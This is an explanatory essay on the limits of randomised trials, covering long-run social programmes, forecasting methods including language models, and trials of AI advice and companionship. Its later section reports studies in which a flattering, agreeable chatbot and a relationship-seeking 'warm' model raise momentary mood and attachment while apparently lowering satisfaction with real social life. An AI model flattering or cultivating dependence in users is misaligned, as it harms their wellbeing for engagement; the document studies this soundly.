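A trial estimates an action's average effect by comparing the average outcome of people who took the action with that of people who didn't, so it doesn't need to observe anyone under both conditions. This works only for averages. The share of people whom the action leaves better off depends on how each person would fare with and without it, and a trial never observes both outcomes for the same person.

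### How many people an action helps or harms

Suppose 60 per cent of people do well in the group that takes an action, and 50 per cent in the group that doesn't. The action may have helped one person in ten and made no difference to the rest, but the results would be the same if it had helped more people and harmed enough others to offset the extra benefit.

| | Fewest people affected | Most people affected |
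|---|---|---|
| Do well only with the action (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Do well only without it (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Do well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Do badly either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60 per cent do well with the action and 50 per cent do well without it. The share helped must exceed the share harmed by 10 points, so it is at least 10 per cent. It is at most 50 per cent, because the action can help only the half who would have done badly without it. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 40 per cent. A larger trial would measure both rates more precisely, but it would not narrow these ranges.

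Assumptions can narrow these ranges. If the action can't harm anyone, it helps exactly 10 per cent, but this rules out by assumption the harm an adviser would worry about. A milder assumption is that people who would do well without the action are at least as likely as others to do well with it. Then at least 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5) do well either way, so the action helps at most 30 per cent and harms at most 20 per cent.

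Data on people's characteristics, such as age, can also narrow the estimates. Suppose half the people are young. Among the young, 90 per cent do well with the action and 40 per cent without it, while among the old the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. The overall figures are still 60 and 50 per cent. But we can now work out that the action helps 50 to 60 per cent of the young and 0 to 30 per cent of the old. Across the whole group, it therefore helps 25 to 45 per cent of people and harms 15 to 35 per cent.

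For some actions, researchers can come close to observing how the same person fares with and without the action. They can give someone a sleeping pill on some nights and a dummy pill on others, as long as the effects wear off by morning. They can't compare two upbringings this way, because nobody can repeat their childhood under different conditions.

### Counselling for boys in Massachusetts

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in 1935, provided counselling and other services to a randomly chosen half of a group of boys to try to keep them out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe the 506 boys as underprivileged and aged 5 to 13.

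Researchers compared the two groups in 1948 and again in 1956, and found no difference in criminal behaviour. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord followed up with the boys, who were by then middle-aged. According to Northeastern University, those who had received the services were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have suffered from alcoholism and mental illness, and to have died before they turned 35. If the follow-up had ended in 1956, researchers would have concluded that the programme neither helped nor harmed the boys.

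McCord found records for 494 of the 506, so missing people are unlikely to explain the result. The organisers had matched the boys in pairs before randomising, but McCord kept boys whose partners were missing, which makes the comparison a little less strict. A more serious worry is that some of the harms, which range from crime to heart trouble, could be chance findings, since researchers who compare more outcomes will find more differences by chance. McCord could also have chosen a threshold other than "two or more crimes". The trial is good evidence that well-meant help can fail for decades and fair evidence that this programme did damage.

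### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

Tennessee runs a free year of school for four-year-olds from low-income families. Seventy-nine sites with more applicants than places admitted children at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of these applicants to the end of sixth grade, seven years after the programme (*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, 2022).

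About 87 per cent of the children offered a place in the draw attended, as did 34 per cent of those on the waiting list. As with Levitt's coin tosses, dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in their attendance rates gives an estimate of the effect of attending.

At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had been offered a place were ahead on tests of early skills. Most of that lead was gone a year later, and by third grade they were behind. The table gives the estimated effect of attending, in standard deviations of the children's scores.

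| State test | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.12 (could be chance) | −0.24 |
| Mathematics | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Science | −0.19 | −0.25 |

By sixth grade, 11.7 per cent of the children with offers were in special education, compared with 8.4 per cent of the others. According to school records, 23.1 per cent of the children with offers had broken a school rule at some point, compared with 18.5 per cent of the others.

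These averages are a poor guide to any one child's outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations in mathematics means that a random child who attended would still outscore a random child who didn't about 41 per cent of the time. The reasoning about shares helped and harmed also applies to rule-breaking. The offer led between 4.6 and 23.1 per cent of children to a recorded violation they would otherwise have avoided, and it may have prevented one for up to 18.5 per cent.

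Few critics dispute the trial's numbers. In *A Reanalysis of Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, Watts, Duncan and Rivas analysed the data up to third grade. They found negative effects on test scores that were mostly not statistically significant, and largely no effect on behaviour, but the clearest losses appeared after the period they studied.

Researchers disagree about what caused these results. In NIEER's *One Swallow Does Not a Summer Make*, Steven Barnett, who co-directs the early-education institute, accepts the findings but suspects the elementary schools. The children arrived in kindergarten ahead of their classmates, yet schools were more likely to place them in special education. Barnett also wonders whether their parents relaxed while parents of children who missed out worked harder to compensate. Durkin and colleagues reply that the two groups had schools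 and teachers of similar quality, and that the extra year in school gave staff more time to identify children for special education. This answers part of Barnett's point, but schools of similar quality could still have treated the two groups differently.

Other critics blamed a weak programme for the results. Vanderbilt University's *Response to The Hechinger Report* (2022) counters that Tennessee's classrooms scored in the middle of the range for state and city programmes, and that its early gains were among the largest. If so, the programme looked sound by the measures available at the time. The trial may still be a poor guide to the current programme, because the state has since worked on quality. In NIEER's *Tennessee has Focused on Quality Improvement* (2026), Barnett calls for a new evaluation.

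The effects may also change after sixth grade. Other programmes improved schooling, employment and earnings years after test gains had faded, according to an essay in The Hechinger Report. Boston's pre-kindergarten raised graduation and college entry without raising test scores, according to Fortune (2022). The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* describes the graduation records and college-admission scores that the Tennessee team has since collected, but that summary gives no results for pre-kindergarten.

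### Moving to a better neighbourhood

Between 1994 and 1998, Moving to Opportunity, an American government trial, enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor parts of five cities. Some received help finding a home and a rent voucher that they could at first use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 per cent. Others received an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group received neither voucher.

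Parents who moved in the trial reported better health and wellbeing, but neither they nor their older children earned more. Economic gains appeared only after the youngest children grew up. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and compared the children's yearly earnings as adults.

| Child's age when the family entered the trial | Effect of being offered the restricted voucher | Effect of moving with it |
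|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | +$1,624 | +$3,477 |
| 13 to 18 | −$967 | −$2,427 |

The gain for young movers is large compared with the control group's average of $11,270, but it is uncertain, as the 95 per cent range for the effect of the offer runs from about $330 to $2,920. The losses for teenagers could be due to chance, although the difference between the two age groups probably isn't. If a family has an eight-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, the same move may therefore help the younger child and either do nothing for the older one or set them back.

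The trial can't show why the effects differed by age. Teenagers may have suffered from losing their friends, or they may have had too few years left in the new area to benefit. In their reply to Kaestner's critique, Chetty, Hendren and Katz grant that the trial doesn't isolate the effect of any single feature of a neighbourhood, such as its poverty rate. Its results therefore apply directly to this voucher, but only loosely to what a different family would gain by moving to a different place. Earnings are also only one part of welfare, and an evaluator who counted only income would have missed what the parents gained.

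### Cash for new mothers

Baby's First Years tests whether money itself changes how poor children develop. It enrolled 1,000 American mothers soon after they gave birth, giving 400 of them $333 a month and the other 600 $20 a month. The organisers planned 40 months of payments, extended them to 52 during the pandemic, and added two more years after that, according to the trial's registration.

In their first findings on the children's brains, in 2022, the researchers reported that infants in the high-cash group had a pattern of brain activity that other studies had linked to stronger cognitive skills. Results for America, a non-profit that promotes evidence-based policy, called cash transfers a promising way to support brain development.

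The promise has not held up so far. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, tested the children at age 4 and found no effect on the main outcomes, including emotional problems and high-frequency brain activity, or on three secondary outcomes, including early literacy. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan (2026), in *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, also found no difference on the measures they had named in advance as most important. They found more activity in one frequency band in an exploratory analysis, but say this finding needs replication.

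The latest result points the other way. In September 2026, *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, from the Duke University Population Research Institute (DUPRI), reported that the larger payments had slightly changed a chemical marker on the children's DNA, in a direction associated with better adult health. Like the infants' brain activity, this marker is a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. It is unknown whether these children will be healthier adults.

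Both sides of the policy debate have reasons to discount the null results. AEI, a think tank that favours tying support to work, concedes that generous pandemic aid may have made the payments matter less. Economic Security Project's *The Case for Cash Remains Strong* (2025) objects that the trial is one of more than 160 American cash pilots. The trial also compares $333 with $20, so it can't show the effects of larger sums, and money can make a mother's life easier without changing her child's test scores. The researchers have posted their plans for analysing the children's outcomes at age 6 but not yet at age 8, according to Baby's First Years' *Statistical Analysis Plan*.

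### How often effects change sign

The people behind all four programmes expected to do good, but their confidence was a poor guide to the long-term effects, and the early results were not much better. The boys' counselling showed no effect at first and apparent harm later, pre-kindergarten showed gains at first and losses later, and the housing vouchers showed no gains at first and large gains later for some children.

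But four famous trials can't show how common such changes are, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to surprising results than to small, steady benefits. Durkin and colleagues write that almost all early-childhood programmes produce gains at first, and that almost all of those gains then fade substantially. They knew of no other randomised study of a statewide programme, and described theirs as the only one to find lasting harm. It is therefore safer to expect early gains to fade than to reverse.

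However, Tennessee's results may not be unique. *Does universal preschool lead to better academic outcomes?* (Education Research Report, 2025) describes a study of admission lotteries in a large school district near Atlanta. Lottery winners started kindergarten ahead in reading and mathematics, lost most of that lead within the year, and had fallen behind on some measures by fourth grade. This weakens Barnett's earlier claim that no other study had found such a pattern.

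### Predicting who benefits

An adviser would like to know which people an action helps, but a trial can at best show the average effect among people with the same recorded data. One way to estimate that effect is to train one model to forecast outcomes for people who took the action and another for people who didn't, then subtract the second forecast from the first. However, each model is built to forecast outcomes rather than the effect, and the errors of both end up in the difference, which is usually much smaller than either forecast.

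A causal forest estimates an action's effect directly. It grows many decision trees, each of which divides people into groups so that the effect differs as much as possible between groups. Researchers commonly use some of the people to define the groups and others to measure the effect within them, so that they are less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

All such methods need a lot of people. Suppose a trial estimates an average effect with a standard error of 0.04. If researchers split the sample in half by some trait, the standard error is about 0.057 in each half and 0.08 for the difference between the two effects. To measure a difference half as large as the average effect with the same relative precision, they would need a standard error of 0.02, which requires 16 times as many people. The four trials had between about 500 and 5,000 families. They can support a few broad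 comparisons, but a model with dozens of variables would mostly fit noise.

Even differences between broad groups have often failed to last. In third grade, the Tennessee losses seemed to fall on Hispanic children, while other children who attended did about as well as those who didn't. By sixth grade that difference had disappeared, although the average loss had grown, so a family told in third grade that children like theirs weren't harmed would have been misinformed. The early gains were also misleading, since they were especially large for children whose first language wasn't English, a group that probably overlaps heavily with the Hispanic children who were behind four years later.

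Earlier studies of Moving to Opportunity had found that effects differed between boys and girls and between cities, with little sign that boys gained. Using tax records, Chetty and colleagues found no systematic differences by sex, race or city, and boys who moved young did gain. The reply to Kaestner is more cautious about cities, because there is too little data to tell whether effects differ between them.

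Family income might also predict which children benefit. A study of Georgia's programme, which Durkin and colleagues review, found that poorer children who had attended scored higher in third grade than those who had not, while better-off children who had attended scored lower. There was no way to check whether the groups were alike beforehand, but in the lottery near Atlanta, children on free or cheap school meals also seemed to benefit more. Yet every child in the Tennessee trial was poor enough to qualify for such meals, and on average they did worse with the programme than without it. Anyone using the Georgia results to decide who should attend would have recommended the programme for all of them.

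Differences between programmes, rather than between children, may explain some of the variation. Zhong (2026), in *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?*, compared Texas districts that introduced pre-kindergarten at different times. Where districts took three-year-olds as well as four-year-olds, access raised earnings at age 27 and high-school graduation by about 4 per cent. In the other districts it had no such effects. The study was not a randomised trial, so districts that served younger children may have differed in other ways.

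Age at moving has the best record of any predictor here. Before opening the tax records, Chetty and colleagues specifically hypothesised that children gain more the younger they are when they move to a better area. They based this on a separate study of more than five million families, which had found that pattern. The trial was a fair test because it involved different families. A 2026 study of HOPE VI, a federal programme that rebuilt run-down public housing, also fits. Spotlight on Poverty reports that children gained a great deal and adults hardly at all, though the study compared neighbourhoods without randomising and compared children with adults, not young children with teenagers.

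Some of the factors that determine an effect also become known only after the decision has been made. Pre-kindergarten raised third-grade scores among the roughly 12 per cent of children in Tennessee who went on to both better schools and better teachers. A parent applying to enroll a four-year-old cannot know who will teach the child at eight.

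## Forecasting long-run effects from early results and expert judgement

The boys in the Massachusetts counselling trial were middle-aged before anyone could see how the programme had affected them. Someone deciding now can't wait that long, so researchers have tried to forecast long-run effects by using a trial's early results, by asking experts and, most recently, by asking language models.

### The surrogate index

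*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines two datasets. One comes from a new trial and has early measurements S but no late outcome Y yet. The other is older and has both S and Y, for people who may never have taken the action. The method has three steps.

1. In the older data, fit a model that forecasts Y from S. Its forecast, h(S) = E[Y | S], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new trial from their early measurements.
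3. Compare the average index of those who took the action (A = 1) with that of those who didn't (A = 0). The estimated long-run effect is E[h(S) | A = 1] − E[h(S) | A = 0].

For example, a government might give cash to the parents of eight-year-olds and want to know how many more children will finish school. It can measure enrolment, test scores and height at age 10, then use older records to work out how those measurements relate to graduation at 18.

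The model in step 1 forecasts outcomes. Turning those forecasts into a forecast of the action's effect requires a well-run trial and two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that people with the same early measurements have the same average outcome later, whether or not they took the action. The second, comparability, is that the early measurements relate to the late outcome in the same way in both datasets. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives an example where comparability is doubtful, in which the job-training trial is in Guatemala but the link between early and later employment comes from Mexican records.

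When surrogacy fails, the forecast can have the wrong sign. Suppose older data show that people who have a job six months after losing one rate their lives at 7 five years later, while those who don't rate theirs at 5. A new programme presses people to accept their first job offer, which raises the share in work at six months from 50 to 70 per cent. The index therefore rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. But people who take the first offer end up in jobs that suit them badly, so participants who were working at six months average only 6 at five years. If those who weren't working still average 5, the programme lowers the overall average from 6 to 5.7.

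| | In work at six months | Forecast satisfaction | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| With the programme | 70% | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The programme improves the surrogate, the share of people in work, but lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points. The surrogate doesn't show this fall because it doesn't measure job quality.

Surrogacy can also fail when something unrecorded affects both the early measurement and the outcome. For example, healthy people might find work sooner and also be more satisfied later, even if the job itself doesn't affect their satisfaction. A programme that only found people jobs would then raise the index by 0.4 without making them more satisfied. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden factors could lead an online company to welcome a change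 that raises early engagement but drives users away in the long run.

### Tests against known results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training trial whose nine-year results were already known. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to estimate the link between early and late employment. Training had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table shows what an analyst would have estimated at earlier dates.

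| Quarters of data | Effect so far, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index predicted the long-run effect almost exactly, while the early effect was nearly twice as large as the long-run one. The test was favourable, though, because all four sites belonged to the same programme and the nine-year average includes the early quarters. The sites also failed a statistical check of comparability, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early records. Such a gap doesn't bias the estimated effect if it is the same for trained and untrained people, because it cancels out when one group's outcomes are subtracted from the other's.

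In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test on nine trials in poorer countries. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the final results came 5 to 20 years later. The average long-run effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the indexes underestimated it by about 0.05 to 0.06, roughly half the effect. Errors also varied by outcome, and even the most accurate versions had a typical error of about 0.10, about as large as the average effect.

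Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons why the indexes underestimate long-run effects. The indexes may miss some surrogates; deworming, for example, may raise adult income partly through social skills that nobody measured. They may also forecast outcomes too close to the average. Their evidence for this second reason is weaker, because even the best possible forecasts vary less than the outcomes, and averaging them would still recover the full effect if the treatment worked only through the measured surrogates.

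Forecasting outcomes more accurately did not make the forecasts of effects more accurate. The correlation between forecast and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect. A model can forecast adult income very well from parents' wealth, but a deworming pill doesn't change parents' wealth. To forecast the pill's effect, the model needs measurements of things the pill changes, even if they account for little of the variation in income.

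Bernard and colleagues trained their indexes on each trial's own control group, so the people in the training data were almost certainly comparable to those treated. An analyst who had to use data from another country would probably do worse.

### What online companies have learned

Online companies have far more experience of this problem than governments do, because they run thousands of trials a year and most last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 specialists from companies and universities agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that the early effect on the outcome of interest often predicts the long-run effect as well as a more elaborate index does. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests.

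This is compatible with the Californian result, since the companies mostly ask whether an early result leads to the same decision as the long-run result. The face-value estimate in California had the right sign but was badly wrong in size, which matters a lot if the action is expensive.

The exceptions are worrying because many involve the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell at first but had recovered and grown within three months. Both companies measured activity, which is only a rough stand-in for how well users' lives go. A harm that didn't make people leave would not show up in either the early or the late figures.

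### What experts can foresee

Where there are no early results, or the surrogates are poor, a decision-maker can ask experts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had 208 academics forecast how 15 ways of motivating online workers would affect the workers' effort. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96 per cent of the individual academics.

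Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. For any set of forecasts fᵢ of an effect τ, with average f̄,

(f̄ − τ)² = average of (fᵢ − τ)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

If the true effect is 0.1 and two experts forecast 0 and 0.4, their squared errors average 0.05. The average of their forecasts, 0.2, has a squared error of 0.01. The difference of 0.04 comes from the experts' disagreement, so averaging would not have reduced the error if both had forecast 0.2.

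Experts share some errors. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite informative. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. An adviser choosing between two options often has only one expert to ask, which is much less useful than asking many. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that 65 per cent of individual academics could tell which of two policies had the larger effect, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

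Most of these forecasts were about results that arrived soon after the action. David Rhys Bernard, who also led the nine-trial test, recruited academics, lay people and experienced forecasters to forecast results after 5 to 10 years from seven randomised trials whose early results, typically from the second year, were already public. His funding proposal on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, describes the design.

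In a later report to Manifund, Bernard wrote that all three groups were overconfident. The experienced forecasters gave more realistic ranges than the academics, but their central estimates were no closer to the truth. Lay people did worst. Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks, and giving people advice on forecasting or details of the local setting made no detectable difference. Seven trials is a small sample, so the groups could rank differently on other trials.

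### Language models and trial results

Luke Hewitt and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence on language models in 2024. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports their finding that GPT‑4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have memorised their results. A version of this work appeared in Nature in 2026.

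Most of those were survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions about it minutes later. Forecasting the results means predicting those answers. Forecasting whether a training course leads to a lasting job also requires predicting employers' decisions, illness and other events after the course.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate survey participants, using 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, the simulated answers matched the distribution of real answers 26 per cent better than before the training. But a closer match does not show that a model can forecast effects (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). For example, if a treatment raises average satisfaction from 6.0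 to 6.2, a model could simulate a realistic spread of answers around 6.0 for both the treated and untreated groups and miss the effect.

The most demanding test so far covers economics trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the plans that researchers had registered before getting their results. Each model forecast only results released after its training data ended. The table gives mean squared errors, in squared standard deviations, for 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The last column subtracts the sampling noise in the reported results, which no forecaster could predict, for the 19 papers where that was possible.

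| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT‑5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

With sampling noise removed, GPT‑6 Astra's squared error was less than half that of guessing the average effect. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty ranges were also better calibrated than those of Bernard's human forecasters. For five of the six models Vivalt tested, ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained between 75 and 83 per cent.

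Memorisation probably doesn't explain why the models beat the benchmark. Vivalt asked them to flag any results they recalled, and they flagged none in these papers, though they did flag some in papers she had excluded because the findings were already public. She also removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and the models still beat the benchmark on the rest.

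The sample is a stronger reason for caution. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the registered plans, only 1,459 had a comparable published result that passed her checks, and carefully planned trials may be the easiest to forecast. The figures also combine main effects with effects on subgroups, and short follow-ups with longer ones, so good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model can predict which kinds of people benefit. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* cites separate work on economic field experiments, which found that models predicted less well where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

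### Questions about dated events

Language models have a longer record of forecasting events, such as elections or movements in economic data. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on questions whose outcomes are not yet known when they answer. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

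Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024, while the models keep improving. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Part of the benchmark gives entrants the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August no entrant, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows professionals ahead of bots in contests on the forecasting site Metaculus in every quarter it gives results for between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but those bots used models that are now well out of date.

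Models are about as good as very skilled people at short-range forecasts of public events. These are forecasts of outcomes that newspapers and statistical agencies track, and nobody publishes odds on personal outcomes such as whether a particular user will be glad they changed jobs.

### Longer horizons and single people

One would expect forecasts of an action's effects to get worse over longer horizons, because the action has more time to work through routes that nobody measured, but there is little direct evidence. In the nine-trial test, the error of the surrogate estimates grew by about 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year, with a standard error of 0.005, so it may not have grown at all. The test may also understate the error at long horizons, because researchers tend to return to a trial years later when its early effects looked strong and likely to last. This leaves out trials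 whose effects faded or reversed unnoticed.

There is almost no evidence of how accurate forecasts are beyond a decade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper test would mean collecting many forecasts and then waiting ten years or more. A language model released in 2026 can't yet have a record of ten-year forecasts, and testing it on old trials may measure its memory of the results instead of its ability to predict them.

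Almost all the effect forecasts described here are for averages over a whole trial or a broad group within it. Even a perfect forecast of an average, like the trial result itself, does not show how many people the action helps and how many it harms.

One new approach comes closer to estimating effects on individuals. Vivalt describes work by Raj Chetty and colleagues (2026), who use "digital twins" to forecast how people in job training would have fared without it. Subtracting such a forecast from a person's actual outcome gives an estimate of the training's effect on them, but that estimate includes all of the forecast's error. With an R² of 0.3, about what Oparina and colleagues reached for life satisfaction, the typical error is 0.84 standard deviations. That is more than eight times an effect of 0.1, so the estimate for any one person would be almost entirely noise. If the errors are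 independent and average zero, averaging over 10,000 people would reduce the typical error to less than 0.01, and the average effect would be clear.

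## Randomised trials of AI advice and companionship

A randomised trial can measure the average effect of AI advice, so researchers don't have to forecast it. Most trials so far have lasted between a few days and six weeks, which is too short to show whether a decision such as leaving a job was right.

### Advice on personal problems

The most direct test of everyday advice is a British study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,302 adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT‑4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

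By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice.

Following the advice brought no lasting advantage. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, with a standard deviation of about 1. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95 per cent range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores.

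The control group also talked to GPT‑4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, or than asking a friend. Within both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But participants chose whether to follow it, and those who were ready to change something might have felt better anyway.

Half of those who discussed a problem talked to a version of the model that had their survey answers and basic facts about them. Personalisation raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 (range 0.01 to 0.08). Yet people who received personalised advice did no better than the hobby group (difference 0.00, range −0.06 to 0.06). Luettgau and colleagues favour an explanation that fits both results, which is that impersonal advice left people slightly worse off than a chat about hobbies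 and personalised advice left them level. A small benefit over the hobby chat is still possible, because the hobby group was only one of nine in the trial, which makes the comparison with it less precise.

Other evidence on personalisation is weaker still. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or more confident in their own abilities. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the third group. The second version had no earlier conversations to draw on in that session,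 so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

After five days, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking people, but those whose chatbot had the survey summary did not. Everyone in the study used AI, so the study can't show how much of the change was due to AI. Most of its outcomes were attitudes rather than wellbeing measures.

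### Warmth, flattery and mood

People like friendly chatbots, which may or may not be good for them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this by varying a single trait they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

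Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector v, a list of numbers that pushes a language model towards relationship-seeking. They then replaced the model's internal state h, the numbers with which it represents the conversation, with

h + λv.

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very warm, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, λ lets researchers change the trait in small steps, and users can't easily override it through conversation. The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters at five settings of λ.

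In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions left people's mood 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the cold ones did, and this difference shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups' emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05. Their social health (loneliness and social connection) differed by 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These ranges rule out all but small effects of warmth. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations didn't affect either measure.

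The subject of the conversations did seem to matter. At the end of the month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower among people assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics than among those assigned to discuss British politics.

People also found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Yet each week people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot, especially a warm one. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Weekly ratings are noisy, so some people would fall into this group by chance. But chance affects both versions alike, and the warm ones produced about one more case for every 23 users than the cold ones.

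The immediate and later effects of flattery also differed in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while others used no AI. Those with the agreeable AI felt better and more understood after each conversation than those with the neutral one, but over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent no less time with other people.

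That difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the result needs replication. If it holds up, a developer who relied on ratings taken right after a conversation would choose the version with the worse later result. Users might choose it too. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable AI.

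AI companions also appear to reduce loneliness more when researchers measure it straight after a chat. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each conversation than before it. Over the week, though, loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt supportive.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li assigned 296 first-term university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to AI, but that "making people feel momentarily happy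 is not that hard". In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. They found that Replika had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

### Heavy use and going without

Several studies have linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used GPT‑4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjusting for their initial levels of loneliness and socialising.

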